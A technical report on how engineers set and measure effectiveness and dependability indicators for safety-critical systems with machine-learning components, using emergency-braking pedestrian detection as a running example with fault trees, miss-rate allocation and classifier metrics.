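# Effectiveness and Dependability Indicators for Critical Systems That Use Machine Learning

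## Effectiveness, dependability and what an indicator is

Effectiveness and dependability indicators are measured quantities that engineers, assessors and regulators use to judge whether a system is fit for service. They matter most for critical systems, whose failure can cause death, injury, major damage or the loss of an essential service. Examples include flight controls, railway signalling, medical devices and cars. Some of these systems now contain a machine-learning component, which learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Effectiveness is how well a component or system achieves its intended task in its intended conditions. Dependability is how far people can justifiably rely on it.

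In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera in a car sends images to a neural network. Engineers trained the network on street scenes in which people had drawn boxes around the pedestrians, and it outputs similar boxes for each new image. Conventional software tracks the boxes from frame to frame and applies the brakes if it estimates that the car is about to hit someone. The network is the machine-learning component, and the critical system is the whole braking function, made up of the camera, network, software and brakes. The system can cause harm by failing to detect a pedestrian, or by braking hard for one who is not there when another car is close behind.

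### Why a learned component has no line-by-line specification

A reviewer of conventional software can take a written requirement, find the code that implements it and run a test that traces back to it. Machine learning breaks this traceability because, as Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) explain in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, developers no longer code a clear relation between inputs and outputs. They supply examples of both, and the machine generates the algorithm. The paper treats the training data as detailed requirements, and suggests that the network's structure and parameters could also serve as requirements. This is a loose use of the word, because a reviewer could read every parameter of the pedestrian detector without finding out what it classifies as a pedestrian.

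More careful writing would not close the gap, because people turn to machine learning for problems whose solution is hard to formalise, as Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems*. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, uses the word "pedestrian" as an example. Merriam-Webster defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out wheelchair users. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but "person" is then defined by "human", which is no easier to find in an array of pixels. Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, but it does more damage here because the concept is so far from the data.

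Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training set is part of the specification and must meet the usual requirements for a specification, such as correctness, completeness and consistency. It must also represent the real environment. The training set can also introduce behaviour that nobody asked for. If no training image shows a person under a large umbrella, the specification doesn't cover that case, but the network will still produce an output when it occurs.

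Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that engineers justify very low failure rates in flight-control software largely by understanding its design closely, with testing in support. Developers of a learned component arrive at its behaviour by experiment, and its inner workings stay opaque. Justifying a low failure rate for such a component therefore depends much more on measurements of its behaviour.

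### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines the standard terms for things going wrong, consolidating more than two decades of work on terminology. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never lead to a failure, because redundancy catches them or the system overwrites the bad value before using it.

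Suppose that the detector's training set contains almost no wheelchair users. That is a fault, and it may lie dormant for months. When a wheelchair user then crosses in front of the car, the network computes wrong internal values (an error) and outputs no box (a failure of the network). Avižienis and colleagues stress that the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. The tracking software's list of objects is now missing a person, which is an error in the braking function. If the car does not brake, the braking function has failed too. But if the car also has a radar, and the software brakes on the radar's signal alone, the braking function does not fail. The detector and the braking function therefore have different failure rates, and measuring one does not establish the other.

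The radar channel in this example is a guard. A runtime monitor checks inputs, outputs or behaviour during operation and raises an alarm. A guard is a runtime monitor that can also override the component or bring the system to a safe state.

What counts as a failure depends on the system's function, which a written specification may describe badly. If "pedestrian" in the specification meant a person on foot, the detector complied with it when it missed the wheelchair user. Avižienis and colleagues would still call this a failure and trace it to a fault in the specification. They accept that failures, defined this way, can be "subjective and disputable" and that people may recognise one only from its consequences. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly define failure as a departure from behaviour that is explicitly specified or implicitly expected. Learned components need a definition this broad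 because their specifications are always partial.

Failures can also begin without a faulty component. Bloomfield and Rushby list disasters, including Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where unexpected interactions among parts contributed to the failure, even when some of those parts were working as required. They still focus on component failures because they judge current machine-learning components unreliable enough to be a significant source of such failures.

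The meanings of these terms vary between fields. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, follows the standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action and a fault is the manifestation of an error in software, so error comes before fault in the chain. In learning theory, as Delseny and colleagues warn, "error" means the distance between the function that training produced and a better one. The newest work on AI still uses the 2004 order, for instance *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of software agents built on language models. The rest of this report uses that order too, and calls a wrong output from a classifier a misclassification.

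### Dependability and its attributes

Avižienis and colleagues define dependability in two ways. The older definition is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, with the emphasis on justification. The newer one is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It assumes that real systems fail and provides a test for deciding whether a system is dependable despite its failures. It also lends itself to numbers, because someone has to state how often failures of each severity are acceptable.

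Five attributes make up the concept:

- Availability is readiness for correct service. The braking function is switched on and working when the car sets off.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service. The function goes on working for the whole journey.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Neither a missed pedestrian nor a phantom one leads to a death.
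- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations. Nobody has tampered with the network's parameters, and no memory fault has corrupted them.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repair and modification. Engineers can retrain the network and install the new version.

No system has any of these properties completely, so each is a matter of degree and probability. Improving one can also worsen another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives this as the reason for measuring them separately, since stopping can preserve safety but prevent the task from being finished. For example, braking software that switches itself off whenever the camera image is poor will cause no phantom braking in fog, but it will also fail to brake for real pedestrians.

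### Where effectiveness belongs

A system can do what its makers intended and still hurt people. Khlaaf accuses much of the AI field of conflating whether a system works as intended with whether it is safe, and illustrates the difference with two requirements for a self-driving car. The first is that the car shall position itself in the right lane for its next turn. The second is that it shall not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car can satisfy the first and violate the second in a single manoeuvre. The distinction is less obvious for emergency braking, because its purpose is to protect people, but it still applies. Engineers could tune a detector to find nearly every pedestrian, but with so many false alarms that the braking endangers following drivers.

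Researchers disagree about whether effectiveness is part of dependability or separate from it. Bloomfield and Rushby include it, naming "security or effectiveness" among the attributes that dependability covers. Researchers in Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI for critical systems, treat it as a separate criterion. *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment* (Mattioli, Sohier et al., 2023) notes that effectiveness may conflict with robustness, explainability or affordability. *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment* (Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka et al., 2024) sets out the programme's six main attributes: data quality, dependability, operability, robustness, explainability and human control. It places accuracy, precision and recall, the usual scores for how well a classifier does its task, under operability, but it also reports under dependability that some researchers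 use prediction accuracy as a measure of reliability.

From here on, this report treats effectiveness and dependability separately because they can conflict, as Mattioli and colleagues describe. Robustness, the stability of a component's output when its input changes slightly, counts towards dependability. Avižienis and colleagues similarly treat it as a specialised form of dependability. Suppose that retraining helps the detector find a larger share of the pedestrians in clear images, but makes its output flicker when the lens is a little dirty. Reporting both results under one heading would allow someone to claim an improvement without deciding whether the better detection justifies the less stable output. Reporting them separately makes that decision necessary.

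Avižienis and colleagues found "trustworthiness" essentially equivalent to dependability in its goals. Confiance.ai uses the term more broadly, to mean the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, so it also covers ethics and ease of use.

### Operating conditions and how often they occur

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. For the braking function, it might be surfaced roads, speeds up to 60 km/h, day and night, and rain but not snow. Awadid and colleagues say that assessors can judge the other attributes only once developers have defined this domain clearly. They observe that many prototypes have no such definition, or have a vague one that covers whatever was in the training data. Testing against a domain defined by the training data is circular, because any condition missing from the data is also missing from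 the domain.

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs or situations that the system meets in use, so it shows how common each condition is, which a list of conditions does not. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 5% by night. In a town where 10% of encounters happen at night, it misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4% overall. In a town where 40% happen at night, it misses 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%, even though the network and the design domain are the same. Each of these figures is a probability of misclassification per random input, the chance that the system wrongly classifies the next input drawn from the profile, and is meaningful only if the profile is named.

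Tests to estimate such a probability must draw their cases at random from the profile. Bloomfield and Rushby call this very demanding. The profile must be accurate, the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the method for deciding pass or fail must be correct. Driving around at random does not meet these conditions.

### Property, indicator, threshold and claim

Mattioli and colleagues say that no one can measure trustworthiness in the strict sense used in metrology, the science of measurement. To measure is to compare a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind, as a ruler compares a length with a standard length, and trustworthiness has no such reference. People can, however, break trustworthiness down into attributes and place each one on a scale, which may be numerical or may only rank things or sort them into classes. Reliability comes fairly close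 to strict measurement, since anyone can count failures and hours, but explainability depends on human judgement.

Properties, indicators, thresholds and claims therefore need to stay distinct. A property is something people care about, such as the detector's effectiveness. An indicator is a measured quantity that stands for the property. A threshold is the value they compare the indicator with. A claim is a statement about the system that the comparison is supposed to support. The thresholds in this table are invented for illustration.

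| Property | Indicator | Threshold | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness of the detector | Share of test pedestrians that it marks in time to brake | At least 98% | In its design domain, it misses at most 2 pedestrians in 100 |
| Robustness of the detector | Share of test images in which slight blur leaves the output unchanged | At least 99% | Light dirt on the lens rarely changes the output |
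| Availability of the braking function | Mean time to failure ÷ (mean time to failure + mean time to recovery) | At least 99.9% | The function is ready for 999 of every 1,000 hours |

An indicator can have the same value for two systems that differ in the property it is meant to measure. Suppose 100 pedestrians cross in front of a test car and each is visible in 50 frames, which makes 5,000 appearances. One detector misses every pedestrian in a single frame. Another misses two pedestrians in all 50 frames and detects the rest in every frame. Both miss 100 of the 5,000 appearances, so both have a per-frame detection rate of 98%. A car with the first detector would very probably brake for everyone, but a car with the second would fail to brake for two people.

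Some properties have no indicator yet. *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a catalogue by the European Defence Agency's TAID Working Group, gives each property a definition and a metrics entry. For autonomy and observability, that entry is "None". For testability, it lists things that testers should be able to do, which cannot be compared with a threshold. For dependability, defined as the "ability to perform as and when required", it lists failure rates and the number of faults. Failure rates can also be used for a neural network, but the number of faults hardly can, because it is unclear what would count as one fault among millions of learned parameters. In 2004 Avižienis and colleagues wrote that no consensus on measures of dependability had yet emerged, and the gaps in this catalogue suggest that the work is still unfinished for learned components.

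An indicator's threshold needs its own justification. Mattioli and colleagues leave many thresholds to expert judgement. Siebert and colleagues describe a purchase-order classifier at Fujitsu that had to be comparable in accuracy to the human operators who previously did the job. That requirement is sensible for accounting, where a colleague can correct a wrong category later. The threshold for a braking function has to be based on how much harm people are prepared to accept, because a collision cannot be undone.

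A score of 98.5% on test images supports the claim about missed pedestrians only if the images reflect the operational profile, the labels are right, the sample is large enough and the network in the car is the one the engineers tested. An assurance case makes the reasoning from score to claim explicit. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Bloomfield and Rushby describe its three parts: claims about the system or its environment; evidence, which consists of observations, measurements and experiments; and an argument that derives each higher claim from lower claims or from evidence, up to a single top claim. Once the system is in service, engineers can check whether one of those claims still holds with a safety performance indicator, which is a metric with a threshold attached to that claim.

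Every claim also has a degree of confidence, which is how strongly we are justified in believing it. This is separate from any failure rate the claim states. A week of trials may justify 60% confidence that the detector misses at most 2 pedestrians in 100, and a year of trials may justify 95% confidence in the same claim.

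## Turning a safety target into a requirement on the component

To set a safety requirement for a component, engineers first decide how much harm from the whole system is tolerable. They then identify the events that could cause that harm and divide the tolerable amount among them until the component has its own numerical limit. This is harder for a learned component than for a valve or a relay, because a learned component's errors tend to occur in runs and its correct behaviour is hard to specify.

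### How much harm is tolerable

Countries and industries follow different rules. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, describe several that researchers have borrowed for systems with learned components:

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this rule, which comes from UK legislation, the people responsible must go on reducing a risk until any further reduction would take unreasonable cost and effort.
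- Globally at least equivalent (GALE). French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar rule for new medical devices.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM). A new system must not significantly raise the risk for the group of people whose natural death rate is lowest.
- Human performance. The system must do at least as well as the average person who does the job now.

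ALARP gives no numerical target until someone has judged what is reasonable, and the equivalence rules need a safety record for the older system. Dong and colleagues consider human performance a promising basis for targets for many systems that use machine learning, but proposed targets for self-driving cars still range from matching human drivers to being a hundred times safer. The resulting requirements on the components vary by the same factor.

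In civil aviation, regulatory guidance requires more severe failure conditions to be rarer. A "minor" condition, such as a slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in crew workload, may occur at most once in 1,000 flight hours on average (Pai, 2025, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*).

### From hazards to a fault tree

The next step is to identify which events could cause the harm. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which began in the chemical industry. A team of experts applies guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too late" to each part or data flow in the design to imagine how the system could depart from its intended behaviour. For each departure, the team records the causes, consequences and possible remedies.

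Dong and colleagues did this for a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects assets such as oil pipelines and power cables. The vehicle follows a series of waypoints, recognises objects with a camera and a neural network, and docks in a cage. The researchers first listed what owners, inspection companies and regulators would want from a mission: the vehicle misses no key asset, hits nothing, keeps a safe distance from each asset and docks safely. They then examined the data passed from the object detector to the path-planning software. They entered misclassification as a cause under the guide word "wrong value", with erratic navigation, an unsafe distance, a collision or a failed inspection as consequences. The remedies included acoustic guidance, keeping as far away as possible when the network is uncertain, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects, which is a requirement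 on the component but still lacks a number. Remedies can introduce new safety properties, so the team repeats the study until no more appear.

A HAZOP table is hard to convert directly into a calculation because a single deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues therefore wrote out chains of events, each leading from one cause to one consequence. For example, one chain starts when the network misclassifies an asset and ends when the vehicle comes too close to it. A fault tree combines these chains. Its top event is the violation of a safety property, its basic events are failures of individual components, and logic gates connect them. The output of an OR gate occurs if any input occurs, so its probability is roughly the sum of the input probabilities when the inputs are rare. The output of an AND gate occurs only if every input occurs, so engineers multiply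 the probability of the first input by the probability of the second given the first.

Engineers can run the calculation upwards, from component failures to the top event, or downwards, from a tolerable likelihood of the top event to a limit for each component. The downward calculation has many solutions, because a better sonar can make up for a worse classifier. Dong and colleagues recommend trying different values to find the most practical combination. If the network cannot meet its limit, engineers retrain it or improve another part.

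For the underwater vehicle, the researchers drew the tree but did not set a numerical safety target at the top. They wanted to base the target on the average performance of the human divers and remote operators who inspect such assets today, but found that historical data on this were lacking. They urge manufacturers, operators and users to start collecting it. They also estimated the classifier's failure probability from robustness tests, but without a target it is impossible to tell whether the estimate is low enough.

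### Working down to a number

The emergency braking function can serve as an example, with invented figures. Suppose people will tolerate one harmful event per million hours of driving from pedestrians whom the car fails to detect. The car has 10 encounters an hour in which it must brake for someone. A radar backs up the camera, and it misses 1 in 100 of the pedestrians that the detector misses. Harm requires both to miss, which makes this an AND gate. If *p* is the probability that the detector misses the pedestrian in an encounter, then:

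10 × *p* × 1/100 ≤ 1/1,000,000, so *p* ≤ 1/100,000

The detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 100,000 encounters. A detector that missed 2 in 100, the illustrative limit used earlier for the effectiveness claim, would allow a harmful event every 500 hours.

Engineers must measure the radar's miss rate of 1 in 100 on pedestrians that the detector has already missed, since the same conditions may defeat both sensors. The calculation assumes that every double miss causes harm, which is cautious. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which models failures in motorway driving, finds that only 19.9% of severe perception errors can turn into failures of the vehicle. If one double miss in five caused harm here, the limit would relax to 1 in 20,000. But phantom braking also hurts people. If the target of one event per million hours has to cover both kinds of accident and engineers reserve half of it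 for phantom braking, the original limit tightens to 1 in 200,000.

Aircraft engineers have used such allocations only for hardware. The guidelines deliberately assign software a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously its developers must work, instead of a failure probability. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components. But current aviation guidance does not explain how to turn an allocated probability into a requirement on the network's performance. This is difficult partly because the probability applies to encounters, while engineers usually test networks on individual images.

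### Encounters and images

Suppose the detector receives 10 images of each pedestrian and misses the person in 10% of images, and the car fails to brake only if the detector misses the person in all ten. If the misses are independent, the probability that the car fails to brake is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If they are fully correlated, the detector misses the person in either all ten images or none, and the probability is 10%. The risk per encounter differs by a factor of a billion even though the miss rate per image is the same.

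There is good reason to expect errors on successive images to be correlated. Pai points out that a network that has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, and that successive images of one person are very similar. Vaicenavicius and colleagues, in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), likewise expect a system that overestimates a distance in one frame to be more likely to do so in the next.

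Pai works through the conversion for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. Loss of the warning counts as minor, so the target is 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. An existing fault tree allocates 4 in 10,000 per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Pai assumes that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs, and so halves this to 2 in 10,000 per sign. The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time give the network 12 images in which to detect a sign. The component confirms the sign only if the network detects it in at least *k* of them.

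The requirement per image depends heavily on *k*. The component misses the sign when at least 13 − *k* of the images are misses. If each image has an independent miss probability *q*, the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. This table shows the largest *q* that keeps this probability within 2 in 10,000.

| Detections needed out of 12 (*k*) | Largest miss rate per image (*q*) |
|---|---|
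| 1 | 49% |
| 6 | 12% |
| 9 | 2.6% |
| 12 | 0.0017% |

With *k* = 1, a network that misses nearly half of all images would pass, but a single false detection would trigger a warning. All four values also depend on independence.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar calculation from test data for a car that has to stop behind a stationary one. The tracking software forgets an object after nine consecutive missed frames, and in the worst case five more frames without braking make a collision unavoidable. A collision therefore requires the detector to miss at least 14 frames, out of at most 55 in the approach. The detector missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes, and the researchers raised this rate to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If the misses are independent, that gives about 1 dangerous sequence in 100,000 encounters.

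The researchers had only 67 frames from crowded scenes. The miss rate there was slightly lower, at 4.5%, but with so few frames, allowing for sampling error raised it to 11%. This raised the bound to about 2 dangerous sequences in 1,000 encounters. Crowded scenes made up at most 4.3% of cases but contributed almost 90% of the calculated risk, mostly because the researchers had so little data on them.

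Salay and colleagues accept that misses in successive frames are not independent for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If one car in 1,000 had a shape the detector never recognised, the miss rate per frame would rise by about 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice in a test of this size. But the detector would miss at least 1 car in 1,000 throughout the approach, about a hundred times the calculated rate for uncrowded scenes.

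A requirement can limit how long a gap in detection may last. In the car-following experiments of *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. Even with a low rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

### What counts as a miss

A limit of 1 miss in 100,000 encounters means little until engineers define a miss. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" as an example. Engineers would have to specify which characteristics make something a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the system must detect one, and how many consecutive errors the system can tolerate before it acts unsafely.

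Burton writes the refined requirement as a contract. Whenever an input *i* satisfies the assumptions *A* about the operating conditions, the output *M*(*i*) must satisfy the guarantees *G*. Nobody can prove this for every possible input, so the acceptance criterion *AC* is a minimum probability, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the operational profile:

P(*G* holds for *M*(*i*), given that *A* holds for *i*) ≥ *AC*

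For the braking function, each input could be a whole encounter. *A* might be that the pedestrian is within 40 metres and at least half visible, and *G* that the detector never misses the pedestrian in more than three images in a row. *AC* would be 0.99999, which corresponds to the limit of 1 in 100,000.

Burton also describes how failures come about, building on the chain of faults, errors and failures that Avižienis and colleagues defined. Limitations in the training data or the network's design cause insufficiencies in the trained model. An insufficiency stays hidden until a particular input, called a triggering condition, exposes it and the model gives a wrong output. A safety-related failure follows if later processing does not compensate for that output and the system can then act unsafely.

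An incomplete specification can start this chain, as with the missed wheelchair user. If the specification covers only people on foot, the training data leaves out wheelchair users, and a wheelchair user crossing in front of the car becomes the triggering condition. Testing won't reveal the problem if the engineers chose the test images from the same specification. Adding wheelchair users to the training data would break the chain before the car goes on sale, and a plausibility check against the radar could break it on the road.

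Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, attribute incomplete specifications to a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they manage to specify. The gap arises because the surroundings are complex and unpredictable, the system itself is complex, and decisions are handed to a machine that lacks a person's grasp of the context. It can also reopen after the system enters service. For example, a list of road users drawn up before electric scooters became common would now be out of date. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) similarly treats the failures of an automated braking system as mismatches between what stakeholders expect, what developers assume about the surroundings and how the system behaves.

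### Requirements set by human perception

People can often recognise an object in a bad image without being able to say how bad the image can get before they no longer recognise it. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore set requirements by experiment. Their principle is that if a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's decision either.

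The researchers altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur and noise, and scored each change from 0 (no loss of visual quality) to 1 (complete loss). About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and said whether they contained a car. For each kind of change, the researchers found the score at which people's accuracy fell significantly, which was 0.84 for frost. The resulting requirement is that the network must be at least as accurate on images with frost scores up to 0.84 as on the originals.

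A separate requirement covers consistency. The network should give an altered image the same answer it gave the original, as long as the alteration stays within the range that people tolerate. Engineers can check this without knowing the right answers, so they can use unlabelled images.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although many came close. ResNet-50, a widely used network, was 99.5% accurate on the original images and 99.1% accurate on those with added noise. A follow-up study, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used 7,718 participants and 14 kinds of image change to compare people and networks over the whole range from an intact image to a completely degraded one. No network matched people across the whole range, though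 a few did slightly better in parts of it. The gap was larger than earlier benchmarks had suggested, partly because those used only a few preset levels of each change.

These requirements limit how much accuracy a network may lose, but not how inaccurate it may be to begin with. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network that classifies one image in three correctly, both before and after a change in brightness, satisfies the accuracy requirement. Engineers therefore still need a fault tree to set that limit. The thresholds also apply only to a particular task and type of image. For frost, the threshold fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers switched to a set of low-resolution pictures. The experiments also measured what people can recognise at a glance in a single photograph, whereas a driver watches the road continuously.

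### Hazards that nobody foresaw

A fault tree contains only the hazards that somebody thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that many system failures come from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly, around the machine and its immediate users, and ignoring the organisations and society around them. They expect AI to make this worse, because abilities such as natural language embed it more deeply in its surroundings than its designers may realise. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who used System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method designed to take in this wider setting, and found previously unrecognised hazards in a system that monitors drug prescriptions and a face-recognition system used in criminal justice. Bloomfield and Rushby call for new methods suited to AI. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) is one attempt. It divides the system into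 three levels, adds new guide words and considers the network's internal behaviour.

Salay and colleagues account for unknown hazards by requiring that the limits for all identified hazards, plus a residual for everything else, add up to no more than the tolerable total. They suggest that the residual could come from a US catalogue of pre-crash scenarios, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes and leaves 0.6%. But the catalogue describes crashes with human drivers, and an automated car may crash in ways that people do not. The researchers state that applying the catalogue to automated cars is an assumption, and they do not give the residual a value in their case study.

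In the braking example, setting aside a fifth of the tolerable harm for unforeseen hazards would tighten the detector's limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 125,000. However, there is no evidence in the fault tree that a fifth is enough.

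## Measuring how well the component does its task

Once a component has a numerical requirement, engineers run it on test cases with known answers and count its mistakes. They can combine the counts into many scores, and the choice of score can change which of two components ranks higher on the same test.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a classifier looks at 1,000 images and decides whether each contains a pedestrian. According to the people who labelled the images, 100 of them do. The classifier finds 90 of these and also raises false alarms on 30 of the 900 images without a pedestrian. A confusion matrix sets out the results:

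| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a pedestrian | 90 true positives (TP) | 30 false positives (FP) |
| Classifier reports nothing | 10 false negatives (FN) | 870 true negatives (TN) |

The usual scores all come from these four numbers:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: (TP + TN) ÷ all cases = 960/1,000 = 96%.
- Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the classifier finds: TP ÷ (TP + FN) = 90/100 = 90%.
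- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: TP ÷ (TP + FP) = 90/120 = 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a pedestrian that set off an alarm: FP ÷ (FP + TN) = 30/900 = 3.3%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 ÷ (0.75 + 0.9) = 82%.

Even specialists mix up precision and recall. Mattioli and colleagues write that a precision close to 1 means the model "did not miss any true positives", which describes recall. In a test with 100 pedestrians, a classifier that raised only one alarm, and raised it correctly, would have 100% precision but miss 99 of them. They also swap the definitions of false positives and false negatives, describing a false positive as a positive sample that the model predicted incorrectly, when it is a negative sample that the model predicted to be positive. Awadid and colleagues give another meaning of precision,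 from measurement science, which is how closely repeated measurements of the same quantity agree. A sensor that always reads 12 metres for a pedestrian 15 metres away is precise in that sense. A requirement on precision should therefore include the formula.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but it weights them equally. A classifier with 90% precision and 75% recall has the same F1 (82%) as one with 75% precision and 90% recall, yet it misses 25 of every 100 pedestrians instead of 10.

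An object detector draws boxes, so engineers also need a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to the true one to count as correct. The most common rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. The usual thresholds are 0.5 and 0.7, according to *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025). If the predicted box for a pedestrian has the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to the left, the IoU is 0.75/1.25 = 0.6. This is a true positive at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.7 it is a false positive and the pedestrian also counts as missed.

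Detectors have no meaningful count of true negatives, because an image contains countless places where the detector correctly drew no box. Accuracy and the false-alarm rate therefore have no clear value, and engineers can report false alarms per image instead. Thirty false boxes in 1,000 images is 0.03 per image. At 10 images a second, that is 1,080 false boxes an hour, so later software has to filter them. In the simulated drives of *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023), the planning software received only objects that the tracker had followed for four consecutive frames.

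### Average precision

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and engineers discard boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Average precision (AP), the standard metric for detectors, summarises performance over all possible thresholds. To calculate it, engineers sort the boxes from highest to lowest confidence score and recalculate precision and recall as they add each one. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

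Suppose a test contains four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes which are, in order of confidence, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The first two boxes bring recall to 50% with 100% precision. The fourth brings it to 75%, and by then three boxes out of four are right. The detector never finds the last pedestrian, so the final quarter of the recall scale adds nothing:

AP = 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.69

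Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for all object classes, so a high score on cars can make up for a low one on pedestrians. Benchmarks also calculate the area differently and use different rules for matching boxes. For example, among street-scene benchmarks, KITTI uses IoU while nuScenes uses the distance between box centres, so their AP values cannot be compared directly.

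The braking function will run at a single threshold, and AP does not show how the detector performs there. The detector with the higher AP can still miss more pedestrians at that threshold.

### When the event is rare

When hazards are rare, most of a component's alarms can be false even if it has 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. Suppose it checks 100,000 cases, 100 of which are real hazards. It finds 99 of the hazards but also raises 999 false alarms on the other 99,900 cases. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are correct, a precision of about 9%.

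For a recall *r*, a false-alarm rate *f* and a share *b* of cases that are real (the base rate), the general formula is:

precision = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If half the test cases were hazards, the same component would have a precision of 99%. Developers often fill a test set with hazards because rare cases are slow to collect, but precision measured on such a set is a poor guide to precision in service. Recall and the false-alarm rate change less between testing and service, provided that the hazards and harmless cases in the test resemble those on the road. Engineers can put these two rates into the formula with the base rate from the operational profile. At the base rate in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be correct.

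Accuracy is even less useful for rare events. The component's accuracy is 99.0%, but one that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%.

### Choosing the decision threshold

A lower confidence threshold makes the component find more hazards but also raise more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and Siebert and colleagues note that one kind may be more serious than the other. The invented figures below show how one component might perform at three thresholds in a test with 100 hazards, and the total harm if a miss is as bad as 1, 10 or 200 false alarms.

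| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost at 1:1 | Cost at 10:1 | Cost at 200:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | **15** | 105 | 2,005 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 40 | 43 | **70** | 640 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 300 | 301 | 310 | **500** |

Each threshold is the cheapest for one of the cost ratios. If the confidence score is a true probability *p* that the hazard is real, there is a shortcut. Acting is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring the hazard, *p* × (cost of a miss), exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm). The best threshold is therefore:

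cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

At 200:1, this comes to 1/201, or about 0.5%. Networks are often overconfident, so before relying on this formula, engineers have to check that about 5% of the cases scored at 5% are hazards. In emergency braking, choosing the ratio means judging how many unnecessary hard stops are acceptable to prevent one collision with a pedestrian.

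Engineers must not choose the threshold on the same data they use for the final score, because they would then pick whichever value happened to suit those cases. Siebert and colleagues describe the usual split into a training set, a validation set for adjusting settings and an independent test set for the final evaluation.

### The uncertainty of a test result

A detector that misses 10 pedestrians out of 1,000 has an observed miss rate of 1%, but a different 1,000 pedestrians would probably give a different count. An exact 95% confidence interval, calculated from the binomial distribution, gives the range of true miss rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Here the interval runs from 0.48%, the true rate at which 10 or more misses would occur in 2.5% of such tests, to 1.83%, the rate at which 10 or fewer would occur in 2.5% of them.

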